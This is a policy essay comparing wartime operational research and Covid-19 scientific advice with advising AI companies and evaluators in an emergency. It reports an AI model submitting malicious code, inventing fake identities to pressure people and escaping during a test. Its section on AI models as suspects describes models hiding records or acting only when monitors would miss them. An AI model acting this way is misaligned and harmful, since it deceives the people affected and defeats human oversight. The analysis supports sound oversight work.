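The institute's published work includes a July 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off. This let the institute study a more dangerous version of the model than ordinary customers normally use. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, and it created fake human identities and used them to pressure people. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) lists the incident among three recent escapes by AI agents.

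The institute published an incident report even though the accident had happened during its own test. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it had replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test did not make it attack less often. Anthropic published its own assessment, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute could evidently publish findings that embarrassed both a developer and itself, and it kept enough access to continue investigating.

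This work examined how a model behaves in a test, while answering METR's questions about Anthropic's research required staff surveys, headcounts and figures for computing power. A government tester that sees only the model could warn ministers that it is dangerous, but might not know that the company will have a much stronger one in three months.

### Loyalty, secrecy and resignation

A company's own safety staff are the closest equivalent to an operational research section. They work in the building, can talk to the people who run the systems, and ultimately answer to the chief executive. They also share the section's main weakness, which is that the person they may need to criticise controls their access and prospects. A researcher who owns company shares may also lose money if their advice delays a valuable product.

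Safety researchers are in a better position to leave than Dickins was. Other developers want their skills, and Charnock and colleagues note that employees may be able to move directly to a competitor. A threat to resign could therefore work, as it could for Blackett, if the executive wants to keep them. But someone who leaves loses access to the data and normally has to keep the company's secrets, so the public may learn that a respected researcher has resigned but not why.

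Unlike a wartime section, METR serves the public as well as the company. Its president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about the Hugging Face incident. No wartime section could have sent Parliament a critical account of its commander's operations. METR can also compare companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

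METR itself has to be secretive to keep the companies' trust. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents most of METR's own experts from checking the work before publication.

METR's equivalent of resigning would be to stop working with a company and say so publicly. This would embarrass the company, and METR does not need the company's money. But METR would lose access to the company's systems, perhaps just when they were most dangerous. A company that expected METR to avoid that loss might ignore a threat to leave.

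### Whether an adviser can delay a training run

Companies have slowed their work for the sake of safety. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that it had "temporarily slowed model development", which greatly set back its research. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. In these cases something had already gone wrong, so an adviser did not need to persuade anyone that the danger was real.

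On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company also stopped releasing new frontier models for general use until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

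No public account appears to name whoever recommended the delay. Anthropic's safety staff may have done so, and METR's assessment had appeared 25 days earlier. But in September Amodei had already called on the industry to slow down, so an adviser would not have had to persuade him of the general idea. The case shows that a company will delay a training run without an accident to force it, but not that an adviser could make an unwilling executive do so.

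The delay was also a fairly small setback for the company. Smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A harder test would be a delay that let a competitor overtake the company, or one ordered after a large training run had begun.

### Proposals for resident outsiders

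In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic and other companies have also promised, in a White House accord, to partner with independent auditors or evaluators.

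Charnock and colleagues make the fullest case for resident evaluators. These evaluators could find flaws that an outsider would miss, and could study secret material on the company's own computers, which is safer than sending it over the internet. In an emergency, they would already have passes and legal agreements and know the systems, which may be the best argument for having them. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI after the break-in, and a resident team could have spent those days examining the evidence instead of first learning how the company stored it.

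Companies worry that residents might overhear plans unrelated to safety, or complaints that staff have not raised with their managers. Charnock and colleagues suggest logging what evaluators look at, restricting what they take away, and making them wait before they can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must already wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised.

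Damage to a company's reputation is harder to prevent, since evaluators look for things the company may not want known. If the scheme is voluntary, a careful company that admits evaluators may look worse than a careless one that refuses. Charnock and colleagues mention that contracts could let a company withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. This would attract more companies but probably defeat the purpose, because a company would have most reason to withdraw when the findings were worst.

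They recommend much stronger terms for the evaluators, who would work in the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could make only narrowly defined redactions and could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Anthropic's right in November to redact any non-public information was far broader. One senior employee would have to answer for the company's response. Serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to the government if nobody in the company dealt with them.

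Cotra works for METR and thinks outside evaluators are valuable, but she raises a different objection. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to test. An AI evaluator therefore often has to decide what would count as evidence, whereas a bank auditor can check accounts against accepted rules. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it. Residents could still do useful work before the methods are settled, as the early operational researchers did, but they would be claiming too much if they said they had "verified" a company's safety.

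Government supervisors would have more authority than METR. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter a bank and see its records, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. But employees might be less frank with an official who could start an investigation, for the same reason that Larnder kept embarrassing reports inside the Command. A government would also have to find supervisors who understood the work and would accept government salaries.

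A reasonable compromise would be to keep independent evaluators in the companies, with a legal right to stay and a duty to tell the government about serious dangers that a company had not dealt with. Even this would take nearly all of METR's technical staff, since teams of six at four companies would need 24 people and METR's website lists 27.

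## Whether the comparison between the two emergencies holds

The argument for copying operational research in an AI emergency rests on six premises:

1. Advisers will have records of many similar events to learn from.
2. The advisers and the people they advise want the same thing.
3. Able scientists from other fields can learn what they need in weeks.
4. The people in charge can act on advice within days.
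5. Employers can spare the experts.
6. Advisers can earn trust before the worst arrives.

If these premises hold, a government or AI company could put a few scientists beside its decision-makers and expect better decisions within weeks. Not all of them held even during the war. Coastal Command, for example, could not act on the advice about depth-charge settings for almost a year. The argument can still hold if a premise is weak, but a government relying on that premise should expect less from its advisers.

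Covid-19 offers a peacetime test of the comparison. British ministers got most of their scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government's chief scientific adviser assembles for each crisis. Much the same arrangement might serve in an AI emergency. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023), Stuart Wainwright, who ran the Government Office for Science during the pandemic, names artificial intelligence as another subject on which the office might advise. The inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), concluded in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that SAGE had given high-quality advice under great pressure. She was more critical of how the government chose the scientists, framed its questions and used the answers.

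### Learning from something that has not happened

Coastal Command's scientists could compare many attacks on U-boats. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, and a clean record before it would be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a company has released n similar models without a disaster, the risk per release could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. Thirty safe releases are therefore compatible with a 10 per cent risk at the next one. The next model will probably be more capable than the previous thirty, so those models may not be similar enough to count as evidence about it.

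Analysts can partly get around this problem by studying the steps that lead to a disaster. Coastal Command's scientists learned a lot from where depth charges fell, including the ones that missed. An AI company can likewise count how often its agents attempt something dangerous, how often monitoring misses the attempt, and how often the other safeguards then fail. If those rates were 1 task in 10,000, 1 attempt in 20 and 1 missed attempt in 50, there would be one failure in 10 million tasks, or ten a month at 100 million tasks a month. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate the real ones from tests and near misses.

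Multiplying the failure rates assumes that the steps fail independently. A model that made the same number of attempts, but only when monitoring was sure to miss them, would cause twenty times as many failures as the multiplication predicts. The U-boats also changed their behaviour to avoid aircraft, but the scientists had months of new attacks in which to notice the change.

The first advisers on Covid-19 had little data too. The UK Government's *Chapter 5*, a later account of the modelling, describes the early evidence as "sparse, messy". But a rough figure can be good enough. According to *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (Warner, 2023), officials heard on 8 March 2020 that hospitals would need 90,000 beds at the peak, apparently for intensive care, and had 7,000. Even if the estimate of need had been ten times too high, hospitals would have run out of beds. Advisers on AI get no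 signal this clear from a speed-up in research that falls just short of a company's warning threshold.

### When the advice is to stop

Coastal Command and its scientists both wanted to sink U-boats. An AI company and its safety advisers both want to avoid a disaster, but the company also wants to please its investors and stay ahead of its rivals. It may therefore reject advice it knows to be correct.

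Suppose an adviser estimates a 1 per cent chance that continuing a training run will cause $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so society would gain from a delay that cost $200 million and prevented the damage. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, and it does better by continuing. A better analyst would not change this, but a law that made the company pay for more of the damage might, as might a duty to warn a government that has to consider the whole loss.

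Most safety advice causes less conflict than advice to stop. No executive, for example, wants a monitoring system that an agent can disable. Interests also diverged in wartime. Nobody in Bomber Command's operational research section had much reason to suggest giving Harris's aircraft to another Command.

Ministers facing Covid-19 had to consider jobs, schooling and civil liberties as well as deaths, and they did not tell their advisers which measures they would rule out. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist in SAGE's modelling group, told the inquiry that the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020. He had not known whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. The scientists had not yet spent much time on the question, so there was no unwelcome finding for a minister to suppress. Safety staff who assume that their chief executive would never halt a training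 run could easily make the same mistake and leave that option unstudied. Hallett recommends that governments explain their objectives and that advisers offer a menu of options.

Some of the questions ministers and officials did ask were hard to answer. Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, thought many were too detailed for the available evidence, while SAGE's behavioural scientists found some of the questions they received vague. Departments also sent requests straight to SAGE's subgroups, sometimes with deadlines that the scientists found almost impossible to meet. Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, thought senior scientists and officials should have sorted the requests centrally from early on.

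The government had no equivalent of SAGE for economics. In September 2020 a briefing for the chancellor called a short lockdown "catastrophic" for the economy but did not analyse the economic effect of not having one. The following month Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Similarly, an AI company is likely to have good figures for the revenue it would lose by delaying a model but poor ones for the harm it would avoid.

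### What a newcomer can learn in weeks

Ben Warner, a physicist turned data scientist, joined the prime minister's office in December 2019, when it had no analysts. He had no background in epidemiology, but by March he was probably doing simple calculations to compare slowing the epidemic with reducing infections to a low level and keeping them there. Warner argues that nobody needed a large simulation to see the main difference between the two strategies. He relied heavily on specialists such as Edmunds to check that he had understood the science.

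His case suggests that an able outsider can soon ask good questions, but only with experts nearby. It is one case, and he wrote his account three years later, knowing how the epidemic had turned out. He is fairly candid, saying he does not think he was arguing for a lockdown in late February.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly scientists from other fields can learn AI safety work. The division below is therefore a judgement.

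| Task in an AI emergency | Could a good scientist new to AI do it within weeks? |
|---|---|
| Estimate from logs how often something happened | Yes, since sampling and error rates work as they do in other sciences |
| Check whether a conclusion follows from test results | Mostly, if someone explains how the tests worked |
| Compare the costs of a partial and a full shutdown | Yes, with help from engineers and economists |
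| Judge whether a model is hiding an ability | Probably not, without long experience of testing models |
| Find and remove a backdoor | No, because few specialists can do it reliably |
| Secure or shut down a company's systems | No, unless the person already knows those systems |

The tasks that newcomers can do resemble most wartime operational research. The other tasks need specialists and are closer to the work of the technical establishments.

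Specialists can share a mistaken assumption, which is one reason to include outsiders even when there are plenty of experts. Until mid-March 2020, the government planned to let a manageable wave of infection pass through the country. According to the BBC, Vallance later said the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the wave so precisely. Warner's brother Marc, who ran a data science company, had already prepared slides arguing that the government should test the reasoning behind the plan.

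But outsiders can be wrong too, and a leader can use them to put off a decision. In September 2020 Johnson held a meeting with scientists who disagreed with SAGE's approach. The inquiry judged that England's restrictions over the following weeks were too weak to stop the virus spreading. It is hard to know how much the meeting affected those restrictions.

### Acting in time

Both the scientists and the ministers were slow in March 2020. On 5 March SAGE said the evidence supported some isolation measures within one to two weeks. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as SAGE had estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. At SAGE's meeting that day David Halpern, who led a team applying behavioural science to policy, wrote "We are not ready" on a piece of paper, and Warner replaced the last two words with an obscenity,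 according to the Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023).

The government issued voluntary restrictions on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. That number comes from a model, so it is uncertain, but even a much smaller one would show how much harm a week's delay can do.

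Part of the problem was that ministers had no detailed plan to carry out. When Warner saw the government's Coronavirus Action Plan at the beginning of March, he thought it was meant for the public and asked where the real one was. Officials were also writing a protocol for moving from the "contain" phase to the "delay" phase. On 8 March the head of the civil contingencies staff told Warner that the protocol dealt with formal triggers and that they still had to define the practical actions. An AI company could make the same mistake by deciding which test result counts as dangerous without deciding how it will respond to that result.

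Later in the year the advice was clearer, but governments still hesitated. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October that they needed further restrictions, but did not begin a two-week lockdown until 23 October. If infections were doubling every week, for example, they would have increased about sixfold in those 18 days.

AI companies have a great advantage over both the wartime Commands and the ministers because they can shut down a model on their own computers within minutes, although this may harm customers who depend on it. But if someone steals and publishes a model's weights, the companies cannot recall them, and the time for useful advice may be over before a government has assembled its advisers.

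Advice also had to reach ministers in a form they could use. SAGE's minutes gave a single agreed view, and Vallance and Whitty explained it to the prime minister. One member estimated that reaching agreement took two days at most. The single view kept ministers from picking a favourite scientist, as Churchill had with Cherwell, but the minutes left out minority opinions. Hallett thought the system worked on balance, and wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and why it is uncertain.

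The two men had to explain some ideas many times. Vallance wrote in his notes for 22 July 2020 that Johnson "just couldn't get" doubling times, on which the timing of any lockdown depended. Ministers also mistook scenarios, which explore what would happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts. Unlike a scientist at Bomber Command, who could ask the staff officer down the corridor, SAGE's members seldom heard how ministers had used their work, so they could not tell which explanations had failed.

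Warner provided some of this contact by observing nearly all of SAGE's meetings. He spoke only about ten times in eighteen months, and mostly used private conversations to check whether the government's discussions matched the science. Newspapers criticised him and Dominic Cummings, Johnson's senior adviser, for attending. The criticism had some merit, because scientists may speak less freely in front of political staff. But Warner's silence in most meetings reduced this risk, and Downing Street needed someone who had heard the scientists' arguments as well as their conclusions.

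### Finding experts who can leave their jobs

More than 350 scientists contributed to SAGE's work between January 2020 and February 2022. Most were unpaid, and many were still doing their university jobs. Their employers were willing to help, but the Government Office for Science's *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups* describes the burden on universities as "unprecedented". The government eventually paid some universities to cover the scientists' teaching.

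During a crisis, a frontier developer would find it harder to replace its best safety researcher than a university would to find someone else to give a lecture. The SAGE experience therefore gives reason to hope that scientists would be willing to serve, but little basis for predicting whether AI companies would release them.

Even the scientists may be less willing next time. Several received threats, Whitty needed police protection for nine months, and Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish government, did not know whether she would serve on such a group again. Hallett recommends paying people who must take time away from their jobs and giving them security advice. In its response, the UK Government (2026) promised guidance by 2027 on when to compensate universities and private companies whose staff do extensive work for SAGE. Compensation may help in a long emergency, but it is unlikely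 on its own to persuade a company to release staff if it fears falling behind its competitors.

The shortage of time also narrowed the choice of people. Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of SAGE's members with its secretariat, and Vallance acknowledged a tendency to choose scientists who were already known. One modeller complained that people from two London institutions dominated the modelling group and that a wider group would have given sounder advice. Morse had recruited in much the same way for the US Navy. Recruiting this way quickly brings together people who can work with each other, but they may share the same assumptions. This is a particular danger in AI safety, where many of the leading people know each other.

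Hallett proposed a register of willing experts, refreshed by open applications. The government replied that it already had a register and would improve it, but that open calls might attract more applicants than it could assess. Whitty also warned that very large groups leave less room for debate. A register could still include some people the organisers had never met, as long as somebody tested them beforehand.

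### Earning trust before the worst

Dowding came to trust his scientists during the air exercises of 1939. Britain's ministers also held an exercise, Nimbus, on 12 February 2020, before the first lockdown. Its scenario was set on 14 April, with 840,000 deaths expected in the country over 16 weeks. The imaginary epidemic was already approaching its peak, so the decisions were mainly about health care and handling the dead.

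Warner, who observed Nimbus, thought it brought home the scale of the threat but did not test the government's strategy. To test that, the exercise would have had to begin in February or early March, when ministers could still choose to suppress the virus. An exercise that starts too late can make people more comfortable with a bad plan. One useful result of Nimbus was that Warner attended SAGE. He suggested this to Vallance as people were leaving and was at a meeting the next day.

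The closer working relationships mostly came later. Officials and scientists set up a better system for requesting advice in the summer of 2020. That December the head of the government's Covid-19 taskforce began attending SAGE, and during 2021 a leading modeller, Angela McLean, often went to the taskforce's meetings to answer questions. She also arranged for two modellers to join the taskforce part-time. These changes resembled the wartime arrangements and took roughly as long to develop as the first operational research section had, so an AI emergency might be over before similar changes began.

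Advisers can build trust earlier by doing useful work in quiet periods, as Fighter Command's observers did. This is harder when they mostly warn about disasters that do not happen, because the client cannot tell whether the advisers averted a danger or imagined it. An AI adviser could also make smaller predictions that the company can check within weeks, such as how often a new monitor will miss a planted fault.

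### AI models as analysts and as suspects

Wartime scientists had help from clerks and punched-card machines but did nearly all the analysis themselves. AI models can now sort records, write software and run statistical tests in hours. With such help, a newcomer could contribute sooner, and a government might need to borrow fewer people.

The wartime sections never had to consider whether their tools were deceiving them. A punched-card machine could make a mistake, but it could not leave out records to avoid being switched off. If investigators suspect an AI model of concealing what it has done, they cannot safely rely on it, or on a closely related model, to read the evidence. Another developer's model would be safer, but it may share some of the same weaknesses, and the company under investigation will not want to send its secrets to a rival.

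People can check a sample of the model's work, but a sample can miss rare errors. Suppose the model reads a million log entries and labels nearly all of them harmless. If investigators check 60 of those at random and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the labels are wrong. That still allows almost 50,000 errors, and a model trying to hide an escape might need to mislabel only one entry.

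Random checks are good at catching carelessness but almost useless against a model that hides a few important records. To detect such hiding, investigators need evidence the model could not have altered, such as network records on a separate system, and someone who knows which entries to read personally. The evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in already had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. AI models may therefore reduce how many analysts an emergency requires while making the most experienced ones harder to replace.

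### What other writers have concluded

Cummings, who brought Warner into Downing Street, draws lessons for governments and AI companies from R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the wartime Air Staff. Jones was 28 when Churchill summoned him in 1940 to discuss the radio beams that guided German bombers. In *People, ideas, machines VII*, Cummings argues that such successes came from rare individuals who protected their work from the normal civil service. He says that after the war, committees replaced individual responsibility and analysts moved away from the front line.

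Operational research supports Cummings on keeping analysts close to the fighting. It gives less support to his idea of rare individuals working apart from the bureaucracy, since scientific civil servants started the first section and Larnder wanted every report to go through the staff. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports that the inquiry blamed Cummings and Johnson for most of a "toxic and chaotic" culture that made good advice and decisions harder. Yet Cummings was right that Downing Street needed an analyst. He got one the day after the general election by making Warner a special adviser, a political post that the government could fill quickly.

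Cummings is also wary of calls for a "Manhattan Project for AGI", which would bring the best AI researchers together in one secure place. He points out that Soviet spies penetrated the original project so thoroughly that Stalin knew more than Truman about many critical aspects of it. A smaller team of advisers with access to several companies' secrets would also be an attractive target for spies.

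Hallett puts more faith in institutional measures such as registers, clear channels for requests and standard terms of appointment. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defended SAGE more strongly, arguing that nobody had offered a convincing alternative. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, object that the inquiry never explored why the advisers had accepted faulty assumptions. Heneghan has a stake in the question, as one of the dissenting scientists Johnson consulted, but the objection is fair, because better channels would have carried the mistaken advice of early March to ministers more efficiently without correcting it.

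*High leverage interventions* (2010) compares Blackett's work on air defence with Jay Forrester's Cold War work on a North American air defence system and Archimedes' defence of Syracuse against the Romans. It draws mixed lessons but concludes that operational research can still do high-stakes work. Three famous cases cannot show how often such efforts fail, and the Romans eventually took Syracuse. Moreover, the scientist and the client in all three cases wanted to keep out the same enemy.

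*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck, 2025) offers a more pessimistic comparison. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the officials who favoured overthrowing Saddam Hussein were one of several factions in the US government. The attacks strengthened them, although Iraq was not responsible, and they then carried out their policy badly. Buck thinks an AI disaster could similarly empower a group that already has a plan, whether or not the plan suits the disaster. He admits he is not an expert on the war, and one reader replied that he had ignored oil. But the bombing dispute of 1942 fits his argument, since Cherwell's figures supported a policy the government had already adopted.

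If Buck is right, advisers who begin work after a disaster may be too late to influence the important choice. Another reader therefore urged people to prepare clear plans for governing AI after such a disaster. The State Department had prepared plans for post-war Iraq, but the officials who ran the occupation largely ignored them.
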